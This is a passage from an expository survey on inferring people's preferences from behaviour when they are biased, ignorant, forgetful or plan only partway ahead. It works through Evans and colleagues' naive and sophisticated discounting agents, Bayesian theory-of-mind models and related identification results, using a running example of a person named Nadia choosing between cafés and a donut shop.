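Here R is the reward function, s′ is the state the action leads to, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and E is the average over the possible values of s′ and a′. To judge the first step of a walk, the agent therefore has to predict its later steps. This agent predicts them correctly because it assumes it will choose a′ by the same softmax rule it actually uses, and will make the same mistakes.

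To add hyperbolic discounting, Evans and his co-authors introduce a delay d, which counts the steps between the present and the moment the agent is thinking about:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Each step further ahead adds 1 to d and so shrinks the reward. When the agent really acts, d is 0.

These formulas leave open how the agent predicts a′, its own next action. A naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which assumes that when it reaches s′ it will weigh the options there as it does now, from a distance. A sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), because it foresees that s′ will then be the present and immediate rewards will count in full. The two agents are otherwise identical, with the same rewards, k and noise. For the formal definition, Evans and his co-authors refer to a 1999 paper by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew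 Rabin.

### Two routes to the café

Suppose Nadia moves to a new office. A donut is worth 6 points to her, and a café meal is worth 12. The donut shop is three steps from the door. The café is five steps away if she passes the donut shop, or six if she takes a detour that avoids it. Suppose also that k = 1 and that the effort of walking and the noise are negligible.

| Option | Value at the office | Value at the donut shop's door |
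|---|---|---|
| Donut | 6/4 = 1.50 | 6/1 = 6 |
| Café, past the donut shop | 12/6 = 2.00 | 12/3 = 4 |
| Café, by the detour | 12/7 = 1.71 | |

If Nadia is naive, she plans with the values in the first column and picks the short route to the café. She expects to walk past the donut shop, because from the office the café is worth 2.00 and the donut 1.50. When she reaches the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 6 and the café 4, so she goes in.

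If she is sophisticated, she compares 6 with 4 before she leaves. She concludes that the short route will end in a donut, which is worth only 1.50 to her now. The detour is worth 1.71, so she takes it and eats at the café.

The sophisticated Nadia would give in at the donut shop's door just as readily as the naive one. If roadworks closed the detour, she would correctly expect to give in, and would go and have a donut. If the café were worth 20 points instead of 12, its value at the donut shop's door would be 20/3, or about 6.7. She would foresee that she could resist the donut, and would take the short route.

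At the office, Nadia prefers to take the detour, but at the door she would have preferred the donut. The textbook describes this as a conflict between an agent's successive selves, and points out that the later selves would get more of what they want if the first one were naive.

In Evans and colleagues' restaurant model, each restaurant gives the agent an immediate reward on arrival and a delayed reward one step later. The first could represent how good the food tastes and the second how the person feels afterwards. Suppose the donut gives Nadia 7 points at once and then −1, and the café gives her 4 and then 8. The totals are still 6 and 12. But at the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 7 − 1/2 = 6.5 and the café 4/3 + 8/4, or about 3.3, so the temptation is stronger than before. At the office she still prefers the café, by about 1.8 to 1.55.

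### Adding beliefs

So far Nadia knows which restaurants are open. To drop this assumption, Evans and his co-authors replace the known state with a belief p(s), which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each observation o, as Nadia did when she heard about the café's dark windows. The expected utility becomes an average over the states that the agent thinks possible:

EU(p, o, a, d) = E[R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(p′, o′, a′, d + 1)]]

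The outer average is over states s drawn from the updated belief p′ = p(s | o). The inner average is over where the agent might go next, what it might see there (o′) and what it would then do (a′). The naive and sophisticated versions still differ only in the delay the agent uses to predict a′, which is d + 1 for the naive version and 0 for the sophisticated one. Because the agent takes future observations into account, it may walk somewhere partly to find out whether a restaurant is open.

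The two faults can occur together, so an agent can head for a closed restaurant and give in to temptation on the way. The agent may start with a badly wrong belief, but it draws the right conclusion from everything it sees. The model doesn't cover someone who reads a "closed" sign and refuses to believe it, or someone who is wrong about what their actions do. Later researchers have dealt with related cases. For example, *What Is It You Really Want of Me* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) considers people with mistaken beliefs about how a robot works.

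### Working backwards from a walk

Now suppose an observer sees Nadia take the detour to the café and wants to infer V, the café's value to her. The observer knows the map and, for now, also knows that Nadia is sophisticated, that k = 1 and that a donut is worth 6 to her.

She chose the detour over a donut, so V/7 must be more than 6/4, and V must be more than 10.5. She also avoided the short route, so she must have expected to give in at the door. That requires 6 to be more than V/3, so V must be less than 18. The value of the café is therefore between 10.5 and 18.

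An observer who does not know k must infer k and V together from the walk. If k = 0.5, V lies between 9.6 and 12 by the same reasoning. If k is below 1/6, no value of V works, because an agent that discounts so mildly will resist the donut whenever it likes the café enough to take the detour. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the inference on their own map. A low value for the café cannot explain the long walk at any discount rate, because the agent would have gone straight for a donut. A very high value can explain it only if the agent discounts steeply, because otherwise the agent could have walked past the donuts without giving in.

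If Nadia had taken the short route and ended up with a donut, the observer would have learned less, because a naive agent does this when V is between 9 and 18, but so does anyone who likes donuts best. Evans and his co-authors designed their map to separate these two cases. It has two identical branches of a donut chain, one slightly closer to the start. In the textbook's version, the nearer branch is four steps away and the other five. The café is seven steps away by a street that passes the second branch, or nine by a detour past a noodle shop. Someone who set out for a donut would have gone to the nearer branch, so a consistent, well-informed agent would eat at the further one only by mistake. If an agent does eat there, either its choices are very noisy, or it is naive and values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

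In the full problem, the observer knows none of these quantities in advance. An agent is a combination of five unknowns:

θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, α)

These are its initial beliefs, its reward function, its type, its discount rate and its noise level. The type Y says whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every combination:

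P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues chose a prior P(θ) that treats the unknowns as independent and gives equal probability to all values within a fixed range. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the agent's successive actions. Each probability is computed with a delay of d = 0 because the agent is actually taking the action, and longer delays apply only when it imagines future actions.

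Adding some noise makes the calculation less brittle. If α = 10 in Nadia's case and the other numbers stay the same, a naive Nadia takes the detour with probability 0.06 and a sophisticated Nadia takes it with probability 0.90. An observer who starts with even odds between the two types and sees one detour will assign probability 0.94 to the sophisticated type.

The observer estimates the bias and the preference together because the agent's steps are evidence about both. If the agent behaves like a consistent planner, the posterior will favour that type, and the observer will infer its preferences in the usual way. In slides for the paper, Evans and colleagues describe the aim as inferring biases, or the lack of them, jointly with preferences, and add that a system that can do this could help people overcome their biases.

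### The agent as a program

Evans and his co-authors wrote their agents in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models that Goodman and Stuhlmüller created. The naive agent takes about twenty lines and has two functions that call each other. One draws an action at random and weights it by exp(α × EU), which is the softmax rule. The other calculates EU by adding the discounted reward for the current step to the average value of what follows, and calls the first function to get the agent's next action. That call passes on the value "delay + 1", and replacing this with 0 makes the agent sophisticated. The calls stop when the agent reaches a restaurant.

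The program takes an agent's preferences and gives the probability of each action. WebPPL can also infer preferences from observed actions, without a separate algorithm for each kind of agent. To add another bias, a researcher changes only the lines that describe how the agent plans. The companion workshop paper on bounded agents adds several kinds of limited planning this way.

For the restaurant problems, Evans and his co-authors divided each continuous unknown into a grid of values and had the computer try every combination. This gives an exact answer for the grid, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten possible values for each of six unknowns (one for each of three restaurants, the belief that the noodle shop is open, k and α) would give a million candidates for each type of discounting agent, and the program would have to solve the planning problem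 for every one.

Storing intermediate results makes planning faster. The textbook illustrates this with an agent that can step left, step right or stay put on a line. The agent can return to its starting point in three ways after two moves, and a simple program would work out the best continuation from there three times, while a program that saves the answer would do so only once. With saved results, the running time grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the plan instead of exponentially.

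The textbook, at agentmodels.org, is by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. Kumar says it was written because the conference papers were too short to explain the method properly and assumed a background in reinforcement learning that many interested programmers and mathematicians lacked. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced it as a way for readers to learn to build richer models of human planning, with code they could edit and run in the browser. Readers can still do this in 2026. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, nobody actively maintains WebPPL any more, so the site uses a copy from 2019 to keep its examples running.

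### The closed noodle shop

So far, the only good explanation for the detour has been that a sophisticated agent was avoiding the donuts. Evans and colleagues then changed the scenario so that the noodle shop on the long route is closed and the observer doesn't know whether the agent was aware of this. The agent may have been avoiding temptation or choosing very noisily. It may also have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

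Nadia's numbers show how beliefs and preferences combine in the last of these explanations. Suppose she does not discount at all, but each step costs her half a point. The café is worth 12, so the short route gives her 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 and the detour 12 − 3 = 9. Put the noodle shop four steps along the detour, let noodles be worth N, and let p be her probability that the shop is open. If it is open she gets N − 2, and if it is shut she walks on to the café and gets 9. The detour is the better choice when

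p × (N − 11) > 0.5

If she is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open, noodles need to be worth only about 11.6 to her. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, they need to be worth 16, and at 1 per cent, 61.

An observer who thinks Nadia expected the shop to be open should therefore conclude that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the observer can't learn from her route how much she likes noodles, since noodles can't have affected it. Evans and colleagues report this pattern in their posterior. When the agent strongly believes the shop is open, a high value for noodles best explains the walk; otherwise, all values explain it equally well.

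The two explanations imply different preferences. If Nadia was avoiding the donuts, she likes the café better than the donut shop, and her walk is no evidence that she likes noodles. If she was looking for noodles, she likes them at least almost as much as a café meal, and possibly much more. The posterior includes both possibilities, which would help someone choosing a restaurant for her, because a single best guess could easily send her to the wrong place. If she took the same detour the next day, when she must know that the noodle shop is closed, that would be evidence against the noodle explanation.

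### Asking people to explain the same walks

To test whether these inferences agree with common sense, Evans and his co-authors showed the walks to people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They reasoned that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

The first experiment had 120 subjects in two groups. One group saw the naive walk, which ends at the farther donut store, and the other saw the sophisticated walk, which takes the long way to the café. All of them had seen the agent go to the café twice before and knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own.

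Evans and colleagues asked the first group to rate four explanations, which were that the donut had tempted the agent, that it wanted variety, that it preferred donuts, or that the café was too far away. The second group rated avoiding temptation, wanting variety, enjoying the walk and wanting to try the noodle shop. Both groups gave temptation the highest average rating. This suggests that people readily accept temptation as an explanation once they know what the agent prefers. It is weaker evidence that they can infer the preference and the temptation at the same time, as the model is meant to do, because the two earlier visits had already indicated a preference for the café.

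In the second experiment, subjects saw a single walk, with no earlier visits and no assurance that the agent knew what was open. In the naive walk, the two donut stores could now differ in quality, and in the sophisticated walk, the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one subjects explained the naive walk and 40 explained the sophisticated walk, all in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other".

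Most of the answers had a direct counterpart in the model. One subject suggested the agent did not know about the closer donut store, which the researchers modeled as the agent believing the store was open with a probability below 0.15. Another thought the agent had gone to the noodle shop first and found it closed, which they modeled as the agent believing the shop was open with a probability above 0.85. A third suggested the agent might like the second donut store better. For each kind of explanation, the researchers calculated how probable the walk was if the explanation was true, and compared the results with how often people gave it.

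People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for both walks. This is not a demanding test, since there were only four categories, one of them a catch-all that few people needed. More interestingly, false beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation. Evans and colleagues explain that these walks are fairly unlikely even for an agent known to be naive or sophisticated, because they require the utilities to fall within a narrow range. Nadia's case is similar. If the café were equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30 points, only a quarter of sophisticated agents with k = 1 would take the detour. Explanations that make the walk likely for a wider range of agents have an advantage.

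### Two donuts and one salad

The third experiment tested the claim that an agent may prefer something it chooses less often, which is the most important claim for correcting the errors of noisy rationality. Evans and colleagues showed 50 subjects the same agent on three occasions. On the second, it took the long route to the café, as in the sophisticated walk. On the first and third, it ate at the donut chain. The map was different on those two occasions, and the changes included a closed road and a donut store in a third location.

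A sophisticated agent who prefers the café could easily behave like this. If roadworks close Nadia's detour on the first two of three days, she will have a donut on those two days, because she knows that she can't get past the shop, and eat at the café on the third.

The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.05. This figure depends on the prior and rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely. When the researchers removed time inconsistency from the model, it inferred that the agent more likely preferred the donut store. It could then explain the visit to the café only as a random mistake, which implied that the agent's future choices would be hard to predict.

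Among the human subjects, 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of 7 points either way, but this seems to be too narrow. If each of the 50 subjects gave one answer, the standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07

Seven points is therefore one standard error. A 95 per cent interval would be about 14 points either way, from 40 to 68 per cent, and narrowing it to 7 points either way would have needed about 195 answers. The paper correctly calls 27 people out of 50 a majority, but even its published interval includes 50 per cent, and a larger group might well have leaned the other way.

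It is also unclear whether the 54 and 59 per cent figures should match, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If all 50 subjects had been 59 per cent confident that the agent preferred the café, and each had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have chosen the café.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people judge preferences simply by counting visits. If they did, nearly all of them would have chosen the donut store, and about half did not. This finding is more modest than a close match between people and the model, but an observer who assumes random noise would find it the hardest to explain.

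### The standard of truth

The researchers made up these walks to fit agents they had in mind, so no real person's preferences could confirm or refute an inference. Kumar says the researchers treated human judgements as a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive. The grant proposal also promised tests on real-world data and comparisons with what people say about their own preferences, but the 2016 paper contains neither.

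Using human judges is a reasonable way to rule out inferences that everyone would find absurd, but it can't reveal mistakes that the judges and the model share. The subjects also knew that donuts are tempting and that people often eat salad because they think they should, whereas the model started with the same kind of uniform prior for every restaurant. Some subjects may have recognised a familiar story about donuts rather than inferring anything from the route. Calling the restaurants A and B would have tested this.

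Scale is another limit. The textbook's version of the map has 20 squares an agent can stand on, and the agent walks for about ten steps. A person deciding whether to change careers faces far more options over a much longer time, far too many for a method that goes through every combination. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step and name more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement as the two priorities for future work.

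Even with a faster computer, the observer could find only the faults that the researchers had thought to include. Subjects in the pilot study often suggested that the agent wanted variety. The model cannot represent this, since it gives a restaurant the same reward however recently the agent ate there. An observer using it would have to attribute choices made for variety to temptation, ignorance or noise, and might infer the wrong preferences. The observer's model also included the bias that had produced the behaviour, as in Steinhardt and Evans's model of Alice's procrastination, but researchers studying real people cannot count on this.

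The researchers also decided how to define an inconsistent agent's preferences. In their model, the agent prefers the café if it has the higher total reward before discounting. By that definition, Nadia is making a mistake when she walks into the donut shop, even though she wants a donut more at that moment. Many people would agree with the definition, perhaps including Nadia herself later on, but the observer did not learn it from watching where she walked.

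## Ignorant agents: separating wants from beliefs

What a person chooses depends on what they want and what they believe. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* introduces IRL with the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine, and who therefore probably values good coffee highly. This conclusion is reasonable if the colleague knows about the machine, but a new colleague who hasn't heard of it might walk just as far for any coffee. As with the closed noodle shop, several combinations of belief and desire could explain the walk.

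### Two cafés

Suppose Nadia goes out for coffee. One café is down a side street near her office, and another is ten minutes away. She walks past the side street without looking down it and goes to the far café. Beforehand, an observer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she preferred the far café and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that she knew the near one was open. Assume she had a 90 per cent chance of going to the far café if she preferred it or didn't know the near one was open, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise.

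| Nadia's preference and knowledge | Prior | Chance of going far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers far, knows near is open | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Prefers far, doesn't know | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Prefers near, knows near is open | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Prefers near, doesn't know | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.58, of which 0.45 comes from the two rows in which she prefers the far café. The probability that she prefers it is therefore 0.45/0.58, or about 0.78. An observer who assumed she knew the near café was open would have said 0.90.

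Her walk is also evidence about what she knows. The probability that she doesn't know the near café is open rises from 0.2 to 0.31. If she later says she knew, the probability that she prefers the far café rises to 0.90. If she says she didn't know, it falls back to 0.5, because she would then have been equally likely to make the walk whatever she preferred.

Watching her repeat the walk does not solve the problem. If she goes to the far café three days in a row and learns nothing on the way, the observer who assumes she has full knowledge will be more than 99.8 per cent sure that she prefers it. The more careful observer will reach 83 per cent and stay there however many more walks she takes, because someone who never finds out about the near café will keep going to the far one.

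It is much more useful to observe Nadia's choice when we know she is aware of the near café. Suppose that after the first walk the near café puts a sign on the main street, and Nadia reads it. If she still goes to the far café, the probability that she prefers it rises from 0.78 to 0.97. If she turns down the side street, that probability falls to 0.28.

### The truck that wasn't there

Cognitive scientists have studied how people make such inferences about one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost certain it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may only have wanted to use the night drop box. Baker and his co-authors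 call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" because many combinations of belief and desire explain the same behaviour.

They built a model of an observer who infers wants and beliefs together, and tested it on animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where he finds the Lebanese truck. He then turns back and eats at the Korean one.

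Walking past the Korean truck showed that he hoped for something better, and turning back showed that the Lebanese truck wasn't it. People who watched this animation concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared. They could infer this because his beliefs changed halfway through the walk, while they assumed his tastes stayed the same. The sign outside the near café helped Nadia's observer in the same way.

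Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, set out the calculation for a single step:

P(B, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the real situation, O is what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it (B stands for both), D is his desires and A is his action. From right to left, the observer starts with a prior, works out what the student would see in each possible situation, updates the student's beliefs by Bayes' rule, and uses the softmax rule to calculate how likely he would then be to take the observed action.

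In the 2011 experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The full model matched their ratings substantially better than two simpler versions. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were. He would then have no reason to walk round the building and come back, so this version can explain the detour only as noise. The other assumed that his beliefs never changed, so he would have no reason to turn round. The 2017 study also compared the model with a rule that infers desires directly from the direction of movement, and again found that the full model accurately captured people's judgements.

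The observer can also use the student's behaviour to learn about the world. If he walks round the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies this kind of inference by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, so that its actions reveal facts the observer can't see. This is risky with an ignorant agent because the observer would adopt its mistakes.

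Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the inferences are right, as with Evans and colleagues' restaurant walks. The model also assumes that every path makes sense given some belief and some desire. Five of the 78 animations in the 2011 experiment showed the student taking a route longer than necessary whatever he believed or wanted. Baker and his co-authors had to analyse these separately because the model could not explain them.

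### Mistaken about the controls

Harold is wrong about the library's opening hours. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do, a possibility that Evans and colleagues left out of their model. Suppose Nadia is steering a sailing boat for the first time. Pushing the tiller to the left turns the boat to the right, but she expects the boat to go the way she pushes. An observer who assumes that she understands tillers will conclude that she wants to go right when she wants to go left, and vice versa.

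*When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people attribute minds to moving figures, notes that someone who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions can predict the third. For example, Nadia's sailing instructor tells her to head for a buoy on the left and watches her push the tiller left. After a few buoys, he knows she thinks that pushing the tiller left turns the boat left. When she later pushes it left without instructions, he can infer that she wants to go left.

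Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that the person follows a softmax rule, but calculates the value of each action from their own picture of the world:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to action a leading from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. Standard IRL sets T to the true probabilities and searches for R. Reddy and colleagues first give the person tasks with a known R and search for the T that makes the person's actions most probable. They have to infer T because a recording doesn't show what the person expected to happen. They then keep T fixed and search for R in new tasks.

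The algorithm needs data from more than one known task. If the only target is a red buoy, any movement of the tiller fits the explanation that Nadia expected it to take her straight there. Her beliefs about the tiller should be the same whichever buoy she is aiming for, so observing several targets rules this explanation out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to beliefs in which each button does what one of the buttons really does, as if the person had only mixed them up. This helped when the simulated person's confusion was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the confusion differed from place to place.

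They tested the method on simulated people who were moving around a seven-by-seven grid and had mixed up the four direction buttons. Standard IRL, which assumed they understood the buttons, failed to recover their rewards, but IRL using the learned beliefs recovered the rewards accurately. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle also learn beliefs without known rewards, but that this usually proved too difficult in practice.

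They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. Reddy and colleagues used this to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected each command to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would actually take it closest to that point. The assistant significantly increased the players' rate of successful landings. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

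This is good evidence that the assistant helped the players, but weaker evidence that it had inferred what they believed. The assistant reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help anyone with slow reactions, even someone who understood the physics perfectly. The algorithm also arrived at the same model for every player, so the model may describe what makes the game hard rather than any one person's beliefs. The study didn't test whether the method could infer the players' rewards, so the evidence that it can comes only from simulations.

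### Forgetting

The agents in these models remember everything they see. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, study agents that forget. They give the example of a person who checks several unlikely places for a misplaced phone because they no longer remember where they last used it. Each place is a sensible choice given what the person remembers.

In the model, the agent keeps a record of its past observations. At every step, each stored observation of an important object has a probability θ of disappearing. The agent then works out its beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the observations that remain. It can't update its previous belief, because it may have forgotten the evidence that belief was based on.

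Zhu and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a corridor and can look into a room at the bottom, which contains an object such as a ball. At the top, the corridor branches left and right, and only the branch marked with the same object gives a reward. The reward shrinks with every step. An agent with a perfect memory (θ = 0) looks once and goes to the correct branch. At θ = 0.4, the agent looks for longer. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way up and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it guesses without looking.

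A forgetful agent benefits from looking for longer. With θ = 0.4, a single memory survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. If the agent looks on three successive steps and then walks for three more, the chance that at least one memory survives is about 0.37. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of θ, so each agent allows for its own forgetfulness, much as a sophisticated agent allows for its future temptations. A person who wrongly trusted their memory would behave differently.

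Estimating θ is difficult for an observer because the number of possible memory histories grows very quickly with time. Zhu and colleagues approximate the calculation with a *nested particle filter*. The observer takes candidate values of θ and simulates a number of possible memories (the "particles") for each. At every step, each simulated memory goes through another round of forgetting. The observer works out what the agent would believe with that memory, and how likely the agent would then be to take the action it just took. Memories that make the action likely gain weight, and so do the values of θ they belong to.

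For example, suppose the observer considers only θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.7, with equal probability, and simulates ten memories for each. Two steps after the agent has seen the ball, about eight of the ten memories survive at θ = 0.1 and about one at θ = 0.7. The agent then turns back towards the room. Suppose an agent that remembers the ball would do this with probability 0.05, and one that has forgotten it with probability 0.8. The probability of turning back is then 0.20 at θ = 0.1 and about 0.73 at θ = 0.7, so seeing the agent turn back raises the probability of θ = 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.78. Even assuming θ = 0.1, the agent has now forgotten the ball with probability 80 per cent, and the observer could remind it.

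In the simulations, the average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps, and after 100 steps it was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly left alone the agents with good memories and gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It more often told the most forgetful agents directly what to do, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

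The observer in these tests had a lot of help, because it knew the maze, the reward and how memories decay, and all the agents were simulated. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. Knowing the reward matters most. If the observer did not know what the agent wanted, an agent that kept returning to the bottom room might be forgetful or simply like the room.

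### Recovering both beliefs and preferences

Economists have studied when data can determine both an agent's wants and its beliefs. Rawat and Rust give an example with ten states and two actions, where a policy consists of ten independent probabilities. By their count, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that might explain the policy contain 211 unknown numbers, so the policy alone can't determine them all. Beliefs about what each action will lead to account for 200 of these numbers.

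Most economists deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happened and concentrate on the rewards. The observer who took it for granted that Nadia knew the near café was open made this assumption. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" IRL makes it implicitly. These methods don't represent the person's beliefs explicitly, but they learn from the transitions that occurred, as though the person had expected them.

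The opposite approach is to assume that the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 point for winning a game and nothing for losing it. With some further restrictions, they could infer servers' beliefs about their chances when serving in different directions, and they argue that distorted beliefs explain why the servers did not play as well as they could. The assumption about rewards is reasonable in professional tennis. But if a server also enjoyed hitting spectacular aces, researchers using this method would mistake the enjoyment for a false belief about winning.

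Observing people in more than one environment can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can identify the reward function up to a constant. But with an ignorant agent, a change of environment is useful only if the agent notices it. If the near café closes and Nadia never knew it was open, her behaviour will stay the same and the observer will learn nothing new.

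Some economists have relaxed the assumption that beliefs are correct. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method for studying competing firms. It requires a fact that affects a rival's profits but not the firm's own. A firm that responds to such a fact must be responding to what it expects its rival to do. If researchers also have reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that fact, they can recover both its beliefs and its payoffs. Researchers who applied the method found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the effects of competition look much smaller.

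The same survey reports that An, Hu and Xiao can recover beliefs when a decision problem has a known end and the payoffs and believed transition probabilities stay the same over time. On the last day there is no future to plan for, so people's choices reflect only immediate payoffs. If they choose differently the day before, the difference shows what they expect to happen on the last day. For problems without an end, the researchers have to assume that people are right about at least one part of their situation.

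*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who decide how much costly information to gather. In the simplest case, an economist can infer the cost of information and part of a person's utility from their choices, even without knowing the person's initial beliefs, which may be false. Without knowing those beliefs, the economist can infer only certain features of the rest of the utility. If the economist can determine all of it, they can also determine the initial beliefs.

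Each of these methods combines the observed behaviour with something else, such as a known reward, a known belief or a restriction on what can change. They also assume that people choose sensibly given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has tried to distinguish people who hold irrational beliefs from people who are unable to optimise.

### Why uncertain decisions can be easier to read

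Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), proved that preferences can be easier to learn from people who are uncertain than from people who know everything relevant. They give the example of an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests always gave a certain answer, every sensible doctor would treat only the patients who were having heart attacks, so an observer couldn't tell how bad a doctor thought it was to miss a heart attack compared with treating someone unnecessarily.

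Suppose instead that a patient has a heart attack with probability q, given the evidence. Let c be the cost of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c the cost of missing a heart attack. Treating the patient then has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and not treating them costs (1 − c)q. Treatment is the better choice when

q ≥ c

A doctor who treats patients whose risk is at least 10 per cent therefore has c = 0.1, and regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer only has to find the level of risk at which the doctor starts to treat.

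To find it precisely, the observer needs to see patients whose risk is close to the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within ε of the true c with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of observed decisions is at least

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

where p measures how common such patients are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and about 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 1,850. If there are none, no number of decisions is enough.

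The result applies to separate yes-or-no decisions with a right answer, where the only unknown preference is how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. It assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss, and that both the doctor and the observer know the true relationship between the evidence and the risk. Laidlaw and Russell admit that observers rarely know this relationship in practice, and that people may not minimise expected loss.

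The analysis does allow for some imperfect doctors. A doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate, for example. If the observer knows which data the doctor uses, they can calculate the risk from those data alone and find the threshold almost as before. If they don't know, the number of decisions required can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the possible rules have to satisfy a further technical condition. If they know only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data may not reveal c.

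Even the doctor who ignores most of the tests judges the remaining evidence correctly. In Nadia's case, the difficulty came from the observer's uncertainty about what she believed, but the observer of Laidlaw and Russell's doctor knows exactly how uncertain the doctor is about the patient. If a doctor with c = 0.1 overestimates every risk near the threshold by a factor of two, she will start treating patients when their true risk is 5 per cent. The observer will then conclude that she regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she regards it as nine times as bad. Asking her to estimate a few patients' risks could reveal the mistake.

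## Interruptible agents: planning that stops early

Someone can know everything relevant and still choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. Suppose Nadia leaves for the bus while her keys are on the kitchen table. She knows where they are and that the door locks behind her, but she planned only as far as the bus stop. An observer who assumes she thought through the whole day will conclude that she doesn't mind being locked out.

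The number of possible action sequences grows so fast that, according to the agentmodels.org textbook, any agent with limited time will meet problems it can't solve exactly. An interruptible agent plans for a while, acts on the plan it has so far, and plans again later. This often works well, but it is risky when an early action can't be undone.

### Three ways to cut planning short

Evans and colleagues presented their companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, at a 2015 workshop on bounded optimality at the machine-learning conference NIPS. The paper covers Monte Carlo planners and two kinds of myopic agent.

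A Monte Carlo planner simulates a few random futures for each option and picks the option that does best on average, so it can easily overlook rare events. Suppose a shortcut to Nadia's office saves her 1 point of effort, but one day in ten a gate is locked and she loses 20 points by missing a meeting. On average, the shortcut leaves her 1 point worse off. If she imagines five walks each morning, the gate is open in all five on about 59 per cent of mornings (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and on those mornings she takes the shortcut. An observer who assumes softmax noise will infer that the shortcut is better for her, and therefore that she loses less than 10 points by missing the meeting. If she imagined 30 walks, she would take the shortcut on only about 18 per cent of mornings.

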